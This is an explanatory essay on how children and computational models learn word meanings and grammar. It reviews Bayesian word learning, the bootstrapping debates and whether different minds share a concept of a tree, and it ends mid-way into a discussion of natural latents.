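The psychologist Ellen Markman proposed that children begin with default assumptions about what a new noun can mean, one of which is that it names a whole object. She and Gwyn Wachtel gave three-year-olds a new word for an unfamiliar object that had a conspicuous part, and the children usually took the word to mean the whole object. *Can you see what I am talking about?* (2015) cites a similar result at 12 and 19 months.

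Children also tend to assume that a noun applies to things of the same kind, rather than to things that go together. Markman called this the taxonomic assumption. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes an experiment she ran with Jean Hutchinson. Three-year-olds learned a new word for an object, such as a German shepherd, and then had to find another one. They preferred a poodle to a bone. When the experimenters used no new word, children were more likely to put the dog with the bone.

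Mutual exclusivity is the assumption that a thing has only one name. Markman and Wachtel showed three-year-olds a familiar object, such as a cup, next to an unfamiliar one, such as a cherry pitter, and asked for one of them using a made-up name. The children mostly chose the pitter, since they already had a word for the cup. The assumption helps children work out which object a new name refers to, but it ought to mislead a child who knows "tree" and hears someone call the same thing an oak.

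The shape bias is more specific. In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones taught two-year-olds a name for a new object, and the children extended it to objects of the same shape rather than those of the same size or texture. This bias helps children learn words like "spoon", but it helps less with "tree", because the outlines of a palm and a spruce have little in common.

Psychologists disagree about where these biases come from. The best evidence that they are learned concerns shape. In 2002, Smith and her colleagues reported training 17-month-olds for seven weeks on made-up categories whose members shared a shape. The children began to extend other new names to objects of the same shape earlier than children usually do, and they learned object names faster at home. Defenders of a deeper bias reply that children may care about shape only because it is a good sign of what kind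 of thing something is. On that view, the infants already assumed that nouns name kinds, and the training taught them which clue to use.

Mutual exclusivity also seems to depend on experience. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* describes only the beginnings of it at 12 months, and Krista Byers-Heinlein and Janet Werker found in 2009 that it was weaker in bilingual toddlers, who hear two names for most things. It may be an inference about the speaker rather than an assumption about words, since a child could reason that if the speaker had wanted the cup, she would have said "cup". The whole-object bias more plausibly comes from something that develops before language, because four-month-olds already see the rod as one thing.

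### Why three oaks mean more than one

An oak is a whole object, but it belongs to several kinds at once. If someone points to it and says "fep", the word could mean "oak", "tree" or "plant", and none of Markman's assumptions rules out any of them. Xu and Tenenbaum's solution is to treat the learner as weighing probabilities. They assume that a speaker picks examples at random from the things the word applies to. If a candidate meaning $h$ covers $|h|$ things, the chance of picking any particular one is $1/|h|$, and the chance of a particular series of $n$ picks is $1/|h|^n$. By Bayes' rule,

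$$P(h \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(h) \times \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n},$$

where $P(h)$ is how likely the learner thought $h$ was before she saw any examples (the prior). A meaning that fails to cover one of the examples gets zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle, because it favours small extensions and does so more strongly with every example.

Suppose "oak" covers 10 things, "tree" covers 100 and "plant" covers 1,000, and the learner initially thinks the three meanings are equally likely. After one example, an oak, the likelihoods are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Dividing each by their sum, 0.111, gives the first row of this table.

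| Examples of "fep" | "oak" | "tree" | "plant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| one oak | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| three oaks | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| an oak, a pine and a palm | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The second and third oaks fit every meaning that the first one fit. But if "fep" meant "tree", the chance of three random examples all being oaks would be one in a thousand. Xu and Tenenbaum call this a suspicious coincidence. A learner who sees the oak, the pine and the palm also becomes nearly certain that "fep" doesn't cover dandelions, although nobody has told her so.

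Equal priors make her too cautious after one oak, when many people would guess "tree". If "tree" instead starts out twenty times as likely as each of the other two, the chance that "fep" covers pines is 67% after one oak and 2% after three. Three examples can therefore outweigh a strong initial preference for "tree".

The learner also needs the prior in order to generalise at all. If she gave every possible set of objects the same prior, the size principle would always favour the set containing just the examples she had seen, and she would never apply the word to anything new. Xu and Tenenbaum therefore limited their learner to clusters of similar things, which they built from adults' ratings of how alike the objects were. Those adults had just done the word-learning task, and they were told to rate the objects by the features that had mattered to them in it. That makes the theory's close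 fit to their choices less impressive.

### Mr Frog's toys

The main prediction doesn't depend on the ratings. Xu and Tenenbaum asked 22 adults to help a puppet called Mr Frog, who speaks another language. An adult might see one or three Dalmatians labelled "fep", and then pick out the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, people chose 76% of the other members of the familiar category, such as dogs of other breeds, but after three examples of the same narrow type they chose only 16%. When the three examples were dogs of different breeds, they chose nearly all the other dogs and hardly any other animals.

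Three- and four-year-olds, 36 in each of two experiments, did the task with toys and showed the same narrowing. In the second experiment, the experimenter named a single example three times, so that every child heard the word equally often. The children still accepted far fewer members of the wider category after three separate examples than after one. A learner who only counted how often "fep" went with doglike features would have had no reason to narrow the word's meaning.

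Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, suggested a simpler explanation, that people who see three Dalmatians side by side compare them and so pay attention to their spots. When the researchers showed adults the examples one at a time, for a second each, the effect reversed.

| Experiment | After one example | After three of the same narrow type |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, adults | 76% | 16% |
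| Xu and Tenenbaum, children choosing toys | 31% | 13% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children answering yes or no | 40% | 6% |
| Spencer and colleagues, adults, examples together | 48% | 11% |
| Spencer and colleagues, adults, examples one at a time | 31% | 53% |

Showing six examples instead of three did not bring the effect back, although the size principle predicts that it should grow.

The two teams had also put their trials in different orders. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) reproduced both teams' results by running twelve experiments with 50 adults each, varying the order, the timing and two other details. They found that order made the difference. When people saw the single examples first, they narrowed the meaning after three examples, even if these appeared one at a time. When the sets of three came first, the effect vanished or slightly reversed, probably because people who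 had already seen three Dalmatians didn't treat the next one as a lone example. Spencer and colleagues had checked for this and concluded that order did not matter, but in their two checks the gap between the conditions shrank from 38 percentage points to 8 and 4.

An unpublished experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) recruited 511 people online and gave different people different trials, so that earlier trials could not affect later ones. They found the narrowing with both kinds of timing.

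So the effect is real, but it doesn't prove that people perform the theory's calculations. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data using only each person's first set of trials. The number of examples had a large effect. Timing had a smaller, separate effect. People inferred broader meanings when the examples came one at a time, which the size principle doesn't predict. Caplan proposes instead that learners notice some features of the first examples, build a provisional meaning from them, and revise it only when a later example fits badly. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, also found that a simulation of attention and memory fitted Spencer's results better than the Bayesian theory did. However, those results include the reversal that Lewis and Frank attribute to the order of trials.

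The evidence better supports another claim of the Bayesian theory, that three oaks are evidence against "tree" only if the speaker could easily have chosen a pine. If the speaker is naming things in an oak wood, where there are no pines to choose, the three oaks don't count against "tree". Lewis and Frank cite experiments in which people narrowed a meaning only when an informative teacher had picked the examples.

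### Learning about sight without seeing

Children also hear words for things that are out of view. Luchkina and Waxman (2025), in *Semantic priming supports infants' ability to learn names of unseen objects*, showed infants pictures of familiar things, such as fruits, while naming them, and then used a new word for an object the infants could not see. Later the infants heard the new word again while they saw two unfamiliar objects, one of which was a fruit. The 15-month-olds looked to the fruit, but the 12-month-olds did not. Each age group had 67 infants.

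People blind from birth show how far this kind of learning can go. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind girl who at about three used "look" for exploring things with her hands. When told to look up, she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back. When told she could touch an object but not look at it, she tapped or stroked it. It is very unlikely that anyone had taught her this distinction. She seems to have worked out that "look" meant finding out what a thing is like, and applied the word to touch, the sense she used for that.

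There is no such substitute for seeing colour, yet blind people know a good deal about it. According to *Consensus Paper* (2023), a review of research on abstract concepts, they know that red is closer to orange than to green, and they can reason about what gives things their colours. They even tend to judge red heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found the tendency weaker among blind people.

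Blind people's concepts also have gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reports an experiment in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them.

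The size comparison comes from the neuroscientist Marina Bedny's group, which also found that blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colours. Colour is the easiest part of an animal's appearance to put into words, so blind people should have known it best if they had simply memorised what others told them. Bedny's group concluded that blind people infer much of what they know about an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can infer a lot about its shape but very little about its colour.

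So language can give a person a rich and usable understanding of something they have never perceived, but it does not follow that language could supply everything. A blind child who learns "red" has already handled objects and knows what it is for an object to have a property, and she learns the word from people she knows by voice and touch. A language model trained only on text starts with none of this.

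### Could a child learn a concept she could not already express?

The Bayesian learner chooses among meanings that she can already entertain. Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that every learner must do the same. To learn "tree", a child must form a hypothesis such as "'tree' applies to a thing if and only if it is *F*", and test it against examples. The hypothesis is correct only if *F* is true of all and only trees, so she could already pick out trees in thought before she knew the word. On this view, learning can give her a name for a concept she has, or for a combination of such concepts, but it cannot enable her to think something she was previously unable to think.

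This would be fairly harmless if children could put together the concept of a tree from a few simple innate ones, such as "tall" and "plant". Fodor thought they usually couldn't, because attempts to define ordinary words nearly always fail. (A bonsai is a tree, and a sunflower can be taller than a person.) He concluded that most of the concepts we express with single words are innate, although a child may need the right experience to trigger them. Many critics thought this conclusion refuted one of his premises, since it seemed to make even the concept of a carburettor innate.

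The psychologist Susan Carey gave a detailed reply in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). She denies that children acquire every concept by testing hypotheses that they can already state, and her main example is counting. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four" as they would a nursery rhyme. If you ask such a child for one toy, she gives you one, but if you ask for three, she grabs a handful. Over many months she learns what "two" means, then "three", and then realises that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before. Carey argues that the list begins as a row of placeholders with almost no meaning. The child gives the first few words meaning by matching them to sets of up to three or four objects, which she can already keep track of, and then extends the pattern. A child who has mastered the list can represent exactly seven, which neither this tracking ability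 nor infants' rough sense of larger quantities allows.

Fodor's defenders answer that the last step is itself a hypothesis. To guess that each word means one more than the last, the child must already be able to think "one more" and apply the thought repeatedly. Whether this reply saves Fodor's view depends on what it takes to be "able to express" something. Someone who knows the alphabet has all the letters she needs to write "photosynthesis", even if she has never come across the word. If Fodor means only that children must build new concepts out of what they have, Carey can agree, because her theory describes how they do it. But if he means that children already have the concept of seven and lack only the word for it, it is puzzling that they hear number words every day and still take so long to match them to the right concepts.

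The Bayesian account of word learning does not settle the dispute. Xu and Tenenbaum give their learner candidate meanings before she sees the first example, as Fodor would expect, but they allow that her priors may be innate or acquired. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* (2017) adds that applying Bayes' rule directly would make realistic word learning intractable, so a child must use another method. Caplan's learner is closer to Carey's view, because she builds a meaning for "tree" as the examples arrive instead of picking one from a list. But she builds it from features she must already be able to notice. Some of these may be the features that O'Doherty and colleagues detected at two months, and nobody yet knows how infants come to have those.

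## What is semantic bootstrapping, and does the evidence support it?

Semantic bootstrapping is the hypothesis that children use meanings they already grasp to work out the grammar of their language. A child who knows which things are trees still has to learn how to use "tree" in a sentence. English speakers say "the tree" and "two trees", but not "tree the" or "she was treeing", and the child must find out without being told that "tree" is a noun. The linguist Jane Grimshaw proposed a version of the hypothesis in 1981, and the psychologist Steven Pinker developed it in his 1984 book *Language Learnability and Language Development*.

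Pinker thought that children are born with some knowledge of grammar, but a child can't use that knowledge until she can tell which of the words she hears are nouns and which are verbs. Snedeker (2000), in *Cross-Situational Observation and the Semantic Bootstrapping Hypothesis*, describes Pinker's solution in two steps. First, the child learns a large and varied vocabulary by noticing what is going on when people use each word. Then she relies on links between meaning and grammar that hold in every language. If a word names an object, she infers that it is a noun, and if it names an action, she infers that it is a verb. She can then observe how speakers around her arrange nouns and verbs, and use those patterns to classify words that she can't classify by meaning.

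### From a squirrel to an idea

Suppose a child hears "The squirrel climbed the tree" while she watches it happen, and she already knows what "squirrel", "climbed" and "tree" mean. Squirrels and trees are things, so she takes "squirrel" and "tree" to be nouns. Climbing is an action, so she takes "climbed" to be a verb. The squirrel does the climbing, so she takes "squirrel" to be the subject and "tree" the object. She now has some evidence that English puts the subject before the verb and the object after it, that "the" goes in front of nouns, and that "-ed" goes on the end of verbs. A single sentence could mislead her, but she will hear many more like it.

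Later she hears "The idea surprised Anna." An idea is not an object she can see, and surprising someone is hardly an action. But she can classify both words from the grammar she has already learned, because "idea" follows "the", and "surprised" ends in "-ed" and comes between two nouns.

People sometimes use "semantic bootstrapping" more loosely, for how children acquire their first meanings, which is a different problem. Pinker assumed that children get these meanings by observation, but the inference from "names an object" to "is a noun" would work the same way however the child learned what the word named.

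### What children hear

The inference is useful only if adults speak to children in a way that fits it. *Input evidence regarding the semantic bootstrapping hypothesis* (Rondal and Cession, 1990) examined mothers' speech to 18 children whose utterances averaged between one and three words or word endings. The mothers used nouns for all the people and things they referred to and verbs for all the actions. Whoever acted or caused an event was always the subject. A sentence like "The tree was climbed by the squirrel" would have been an exception, because its subject is the tree. The mothers' speech fit the inference about as well with the more advanced children as with the beginners.

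A child also hears many nouns that don't name objects, such as "kiss", "lunch" and "morning". *When Meaning Is Not Enough* (Feijoo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2017) examined 364,196 words of speech to four English-learning children under two and a half, and tested how many of the nouns a statistical procedure could recognise by meaning alone. The procedure recognised 67.9% of the different nouns, but only 39.9% when the analysis took into account how often people used each one. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own counts, in which proper names and words for ordinary things and substances made up 37,540 of the 51,577 uses of nouns, or 73%.

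Even a figure of 39.9% would not refute Pinker. On his account, a child needs clues that are reliable when she has them, and she can use grammar to classify the remaining words. Feijoo and colleagues' data are encouraging on this point, since 97% of the 47,949 uses of words for actions were not nouns. A child who assumed that action words are not nouns would therefore rarely be wrong. The researchers also found that meaning and context together classified words better than meaning alone, as one would expect if children use both.

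But neither study shows that children make the inference. A child might learn the categories by noticing that some words tend to follow "the" and others "she", without considering what they mean. Language models learn grammar mostly from text, so such learning is possible in principle, although they train on far more words than a person hears in a lifetime.

### Chasing and fleeing

In *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings* (1990), the psychologist Lila Gleitman disputed the first step of the hypothesis, arguing that children cannot learn enough verbs just by matching them to what they observe. When a fox chases a rabbit, the rabbit usually flees, so a child who hears a new verb could take it to mean either "chase" or "flee." "Think" is even harder to learn by observation, because a person who is thinking may not be doing anything visible. If children need some grammar to learn what verbs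 mean, they can't use those meanings to discover that grammar.

Gleitman's evidence included recordings of a mother and her blind child, made before the child said any verbs. She and Barbara Landau used them to test whether blind children take "look" to mean exploring by hand because their mothers say it when something is within reach. In the 248 utterances they checked, all containing common verbs, a relevant object was within reach for 72% of the mother's uses of "look" and 39% of her uses of "see", but for 97% of her uses of "put" and "give" and every use of "hold". If the child had relied on this clue alone, she should have connected exploring by hand with "hold" long before "see".

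Gleitman acknowledged that the child may have noticed much more than whether an object was nearby, such as what her mother wanted, whether her mother was angry, or whether the object was furry. But this makes the task harder in another way. In Gleitman's words, "an observer who notices everything can learn nothing", because each extra detail is something else the verb could mean.

Her alternative was syntactic bootstrapping, the hypothesis that children use sentence structure to work out the meanings of words. If a child sees the fox and the rabbit and hears "The rabbit is gorping the fox", the subject is the rabbit, so "gorping" probably means fleeing. If the child hears "Anna gorps that the squirrel is in the tree", the verb is followed by a whole clause, which can follow verbs like "think", "know" and "say" but not "climb" or "eat". Fisher, Gleitman and Gleitman (1991) pointed out in *On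 the Semantic Content of Subcategorization Frames* that this clue is only as good as the match between verbs' meanings and the sentences they appear in.

Young children do use such clues. In a 2006 experiment by Yael Gertner, Cynthia Fisher and Julie Eisengart, children of 21 and 25 months saw two pictures, one of a girl doing something to a boy and one of him doing it to her. When the children heard "The boy gorped the girl", they tended to look at the picture in which the boy was acting. The researchers had made up the verb, so the children couldn't have known it.

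### Guessing the word from silent videos

A toddler might be slow to learn verbs because she doesn't yet have the concepts, or because scenes don't give her enough information about what the verbs mean. Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998) separated these explanations in *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning* by testing adults, who already have the concepts. The adults watched silent videos of mothers playing with toddlers. A beep marked each time the mother had said a particular word, and after six beeps the adults made a final guess at the word. The words were the 24 most common nouns and 24 most common verbs in the recordings. The adults were much better at identifying the nouns. A second experiment suggested that the real difference was between concrete and abstract words, and that the verbs mothers use are often abstract.

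Snedeker analysed a similar experiment in which the adults identified 26% of the nouns and 12% of the verbs after seeing only six clips for each word. Children hear common words thousands of times, and if each extra clip had helped as much as the earlier ones, the adults would have got everything right by the 85th. But Snedeker found a reason to doubt this, because for the verbs, the adults gave the most popular wrong answer more often than the right one, and its lead grew as they saw more clips.

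Pinker could reply that a child only needs to know that a verb names an action, not exactly what it means. So Snedeker also looked at the wrong answers. The adults' wrong guesses were no more likely to be nouns when the word was a noun than when it was a verb. Their wrong guesses about verbs weren't reliably of the right general type either. This is stronger evidence against Pinker's first step than the low scores, though six short clips gave the adults much less to go on than a child has at home.

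In their third experiment, Gillette and colleagues asked adults to identify the 24 verbs from different kinds of information. Each condition in this list produced better results than the one before it:

1. the silent scenes
2. the nouns that had occurred with the verb
3. the scenes and the nouns
4. the mothers' sentences, with nonsense words in place of the nouns and verbs
5. those sentences with the real nouns put back
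6. the sentences with the real nouns, plus the scenes

Sentences full of nonsense words were therefore more useful than the scenes and the real nouns together. But these adults already knew English grammar, including which verbs can go in which sentences. The experiment shows how much a child could learn from sentence structure once she understood it, but not how she would come to understand it.

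### Pinker's reply

Pinker (1994) answered in *How could a child use verb syntax to learn verb semantics?* that children don't consider every meaning that fits a scene. A child might wonder whether a verb describes how something moves, but not whether it means "chase on a warm day". Children can also correct their mistakes. In one of Pinker's examples, a child who thinks a word means "dog" will drop that meaning when someone uses the word for a fish.

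Later scenes can also help a learner tell "chase" from "flee". Someone can flee a burning house, which isn't chasing them, or chase a leaf, which isn't fleeing. A varied set of scenes is therefore less likely than a single scene to fit both verbs.

Sentence structure also has limits. "Anna climbed the tree", "Anna watered the tree" and "Anna painted the tree" have the same structure, so a child who didn't know the verbs would have to look at what Anna was doing to tell them apart. Pinker concluded that structure might help a child work out whose point of view a verb takes, as with "chase" and "flee". He saw no evidence that children couldn't, in principle, learn the rest of a verb's meaning by observation.

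Gleitman also thought that children need observation. *Hard Words* (2005), which she wrote with colleagues, argued that children first learn some words by matching them to the world, and that these words help them learn grammar, which then helps them learn harder words. Her remaining disagreement with Pinker is mostly about how many verbs a child can learn before knowing any grammar. The experiments with adults favour Gleitman, at least for abstract verbs, but a child could still start using Pinker's method with a few concrete verbs such as "throw".

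A child could also begin learning grammar without knowing any verbs. If she knows only the words "squirrel" and "tree", and hears someone describe a squirrel climbing a tree as she watches, she could notice that the name of the one who acts comes first. She would be learning grammar from the meaning of the whole sentence before she knew every word in it.

### A program that learns words and grammar together

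*Bootstrapping Language Acquisition* (Abend, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2017) presents a computer program that learns this way. The program receives a sentence with one or more logical forms, which are formulas for what the sentence might mean. For "You like the doggies", a simplified form is *like(you, dogs)*. The input doesn't show which word goes with which part of the formula.

The program divides the sentence and the formula in every way that its general rules allow. Each word gets a possible meaning and a grammatical category that specifies what it combines with and on which side. English "the", for example, combines with a noun to its right. The probability of one complete analysis is

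$$\prod P(\text{rule}) \times \prod P(\text{meaning} \mid \text{category}) \times \prod P(\text{word} \mid \text{meaning}),$$

where each product covers all the rules or words in that analysis. After every sentence, the program adds to its counts for the rules and words in each analysis, in proportion to how probable that analysis was. It sees each sentence only once.

Suppose its first sentence is "more doggies", with the meaning *more(dogs)*. Either "more" means *more* and "doggies" means *dogs*, or the other way round. (A third possibility, that the whole phrase is a single word, starts out less likely and can be left aside here.) The two analyses are equally probable, so each possible pairing of a word with a meaning gets half a count. The next sentence is "more cookies". For a word $w$ and a meaning $m$, the program uses

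$$P(w \mid m) = \frac{n(w, m) + \alpha H(w)}{n(m) + \alpha},$$

where $n$ stands for the counts so far, $H(w)$ is the probability it gives the word before seeing any evidence, and $\alpha$ determines how much weight that starting probability has. For illustration, let $\alpha$ be 1 and $H$ be 0.1 for every word. The probability of "more" given *more* is then (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3, while that of "cookies" given *more* is 0.1/2 = 0.05. The program has not met the meaning *cookies* before, so both words have a probability of 0.1 for it. The correct analysis is therefore six times as probable as the wrong one, which gives it a share of about 86%.

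The update also affects grammar. In the correct analysis, the word for *more* comes before the noun. The count for that order rises from 0.5 after the first sentence to about 1.36 after the second, compared with 0.64 for the reverse order. The program has started to learn where English puts such words, which will help it interpret the next unfamiliar one.

Abend and colleagues trained the program on speech to Eve, an American child recorded between the ages of 18 and 27 months. They used 4,915 utterances for training and kept 208 for testing, which they estimated was less than 2% of what Eve heard in that period. In some runs they added two, four or six distractors, which are logical forms taken from neighbouring utterances, to represent a child's uncertainty about what a speaker means.

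In every setting, the program learned to give the English order of subject, verb and object the highest probability of the six possible orders. With two distractors, this preference was weak until the researchers changed how quickly the program's updates shrank over time. The program interpreted the test sentences better with training but still did so poorly, partly because 21% of the training sentences contained a word that had not appeared before.

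Some of the program's learning was sudden. Children sometimes improve abruptly too, and some linguists had taken this as evidence that learning grammar is like setting a few inborn switches. The program has no such switches, and its sudden gains came from gradual changes in the counts, which can abruptly make one analysis much more probable than the others.

The model also became better at learning new words from a single example. The researchers gave it "The man daxed the baby" with two logical forms, one in which the man acts on the baby and one in which the baby acts on the man. After 200 training utterances, it consistently favoured the first. For "Jacky daxed Jacob", in which all three words were new, it needed 500 utterances with four distractors and 800 with six. It can handle "Kitties flee doggies" in the same way, because by then it has learned to treat the subject as the one who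 starts the action described. Children may rarely hear such sentences, though. Abend and colleagues found only eight uses of any form of "flee" in over 17 million words of English conversations with children, none of them with an object.

The program learns grammar from sentences and their meanings, and then uses the grammar to narrow down the meanings of new words. Nobody programmed this second step, called syntactic bootstrapping, as a separate method. This is good evidence that a single learner can do what Pinker and Gleitman each described, but weaker evidence that children learn this way, because another method might produce the same pattern of successes.

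### Hebrew

A program designed for English might succeed because of something peculiar to English. In *A Language-agnostic Model of Child Language Acquisition*, Mahon, Abend and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the program and trained it on 5,320 utterances spoken to Adam, who was learning English, and 3,295 spoken to Hagar, who was learning Hebrew. They then tested it on the 50 most common words in each corpus.

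| Corpus | Distractors | Correct meaning | Correct grammatical category |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 100% | 76% |
| English | 2 | 92% | 62% |
| English | 4 | 88% | 42% |
| English | 6 | 78% | 32% |
| Hebrew | 0 | 100% | 46% |
| Hebrew | 2 | 86% | 36% |

Without distractors, the program learned the usual order of subject, verb and object in both languages. In English, adding up to 12 distractors did not make it much worse at learning word order. In Hebrew, two were enough to prevent it from settling on an order.

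This doesn't mean that Hebrew is harder for children. Hebrew words change their form more than English words do, and the program treats each form as an unrelated word. Hebrew speakers also leave out "is" in sentences like "This is a small radish". In addition, 74% of the utterances to Hagar were only one or two words long, too short to contain a subject, a verb and an object. Mahon and colleagues counted the simple sentences with a subject, verb and object in which every word had already appeared in the program's input, and found 391 in the English corpus and 14 in the Hebrew one. After the first 14 such sentences in English, the program's progress looked similar to its progress in Hebrew.

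### Where the meanings come from

The programs are given much of what a child has to work out. Abend and colleagues produced the logical forms from grammatical annotations of the English sentences, so each form contains only what its sentence expresses, already divided into parts such as *like* and *dogs*. A child looking at the dogs would also notice the carpet and the noise. Even the distractors are the meanings of sentences that someone said shortly before or afterwards.

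Mahon and colleagues also used the part-of-speech tags in the transcripts to label the parts of each logical form by function. They meant these labels to stand in for what a child knows about meaning. But the noun "kiss" then gets the same kind of label as "tree", so their program never has to solve the problem of nouns that name actions.

If someone replaced the symbol *tree* with *c17* in every logical form, the program would learn exactly as before, except that it would pair the word "tree" with *c17*. Its perfect score on word meanings without distractors therefore measures how well it matches words to symbols that the researchers supplied. The program resembles Harnad's second-language learner with a Chinese dictionary, who already has a first language. The logical forms serve as the program's first language, but it has no information about what connects them to trees.

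The theories about children start from a similar assumption. Gleitman set aside where children get concepts such as running or thinking, and studied how they match words to concepts they already have. Infants' early grasp of objects and agents may supply some of these concepts. Language may help with others. Abend and colleagues cite early studies in which deaf children without access to sign language had trouble with concepts of things that are hard to perceive.

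If the program receives "Mary blicks John" without a logical form, it can infer from the grammar that blicking is something Mary does to John, but it puts a placeholder where the meaning of "blicks" should go. It can't fill the placeholder by analysing the sentence further, so the researchers have to provide a logical form that contains the missing meaning.

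## Do different minds arrive at the same concept of a tree?

When a parent teaches a child the word "tree", each already has some concept to attach it to, and the word is useful only if the two concepts are similar. Every concept relies on an abstraction, a description that keeps some details of a thing and drops the rest. People drop different details of the same plants, so their concepts may not be similar.

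### The botanist, the villager and the forester

Botanists classify plants mainly by descent, but trees do not form a single branch of the family tree, as the oak's kinship with the strawberry plant shows. In *There's no such thing as a tree (phylogenetically)*, the blogger eukaryote explains that unrelated plants evolved the same form separately, and asks readers to imagine amphibian birds, mammal birds and insect birds, all with feathers and beaks, which only an expert could tell apart. Botanists therefore use "tree" to mean a growth form, a way for a plant to be tall and woody.

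Most people sort plants by appearance and use. Anthropologists call this everyday classification folk biology, and its categories vary between languages. The Danish word *træ*, for example, means both "tree" and "wood". A banana plant has no wood, so botanists don't classify it as a tree, but many people who grow bananas call it one.

A forester estimating timber cares about the volume and quality of the trunks, and may leave saplings out of the count. Places Journal's *Tree Thinking* describes planners who treat trees as a way to capture carbon, a building material, or a barrier against traffic noise. If they all walked through an oak wood, they would agree about nearly everything they saw, but they would start to disagree over the logs at a sawmill.

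### Is a log a tree?

John Wentworth and Charlie Steiner, who both work on making AI systems do what people want, once argued about this question online. They mainly wanted to know whether an AI system could learn what people mean by "human values", and they used trees as a simpler case.

Steiner held that having a word doesn't guarantee that it stands for one definite thing. Wentworth asked him to imagine a group that split off from the rest of humanity so long ago that they had to invent their own language. If they lived among trees, Wentworth thought, they would clearly end up with a word that matched our "tree". He also proposed a test in which two people in separate but identical rooms are each asked to point to the tree. If they consistently point to the same thing, that is good evidence of a pattern in the world and not just in their heads.

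Steiner replied by asking which of several awkward cases count as trees: an acorn, a sprouted acorn in a plastic bag, the same acorn in the ground, a dead tree that has fallen over, a log, and a log without its bark. He expected some culture to disagree with Wentworth about at least two of these, and Wentworth's own answers to change with the context.

Wentworth said these were the wrong questions, because a concept can be precise even if its edges are not. For example, if a group's measurements form a bell curve, a mean of 3.55 and a variance of 2.08 describe the group exactly, even when it is unclear whether a point far from the mean belongs to it. In his view, "tree" stands for a precise statistical description of what trees are like, and that description stays precise even if it is uncertain whether a log counts as a tree.

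Steiner answered that this assumes a person who sometimes calls logs trees has one concept and is unsure what it covers. She might just as well have two related concepts and choose between them by context. Wentworth thought that one concept would allow better predictions, because someone who examines logs can learn things that are also true of saplings. With separate concepts for saplings and logs, she would miss this. If she did notice, he argued, she would be using the two concepts as one.

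Wentworth is right about edges, but his argument from prediction is weaker. You can learn a lot about cows by studying milk, even though milk is not a cow. A log is good evidence about a living tree's wood but poor evidence about how much water the tree needs, so whether grouping logs with living trees is useful depends on what you want to predict. Wentworth himself said the matter was not quite as simple as he had made it sound.

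### How much do people's interests decide?

Wentworth accepts that interests affect which concepts a mind has. An alien who watched the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree. But he claims that interests only select from a discrete set of abstractions. In his view, a mind can use the concept "tree" or do without it, but there is no continuous range of concepts that differ slightly from "tree".

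A critic compared concepts to the colours in a compressed picture. If you store a photograph of a dog using only 100 colours, the best palette will change slightly if the dog turns its head, or if you use a different program to choose the colours. The critic suggested that concepts should also change slightly from one mind to the next.

Wentworth agreed that they would change *slightly*, but his claim was about bigger differences. Given a chart with six clumps of dots in two rows of three, one program might find the six clumps, another only the two rows, another only the three columns, and a poor one might lump everything together. Two programs that both find six clumps will put the centres in slightly different places, but no smooth series of groupings leads from six clumps to one.

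This works only if there are gaps between the clumps. In a place where everything that grows is either a tall pine or short grass, almost any learner should divide the plants the same way. Hazel and hawthorn can grow as bushes or as small trees, so where they are common, a learner could reasonably draw the line in several places. We therefore have to check, for each kind of thing, whether the available abstractions are discrete.

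Some evidence suggests that "tree" is one of the easier cases. The comment *Acknowledge that all of our categories are weird and a little arbitrary* mentions Wentworth's observation that a small change in one part of an image-generating neural network can add trees to its pictures or remove them, although nobody taught the network to separate trees from everything else. However, people usually take and choose the pictures that such networks learn from, so human interests may already have shaped what the networks can learn from them.

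### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize the idea in *Natural Latents*. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a statistical world model of the same environment. Such a model usually contains latent variables, quantities that an agent infers to explain its data but never observes directly. Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about what they can observe, but they may use different latent variables. This possible difference is close to Quine's worry about translation, except that it concerns what goes on inside the agents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that one of her latent variables is a function of Bob's, so that knowing the value of his would be enough to work out the value of hers.

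The main example is a container of gas that has settled to an even temperature. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the exact states of all the molecules in two parts of the container some distance apart, and let $\Lambda$ be the temperature. $\Lambda$ meets two conditions, at least approximately.

The first is mediation. Once you know the temperature, the molecules on the left tell you nothing more about those on the right:

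$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The other condition is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out the temperature. There are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Some variables meet only one. Whether the gas is above 20 °C is redundant, since you can determine it from either side, but it doesn't mediate, because you could still learn from the left side *how far* above 20 °C the right side is. The temperature together with the position of one molecule on the left mediates, but it isn't redundant, because you can't determine that molecule's position from the right side.

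### Why the translation works

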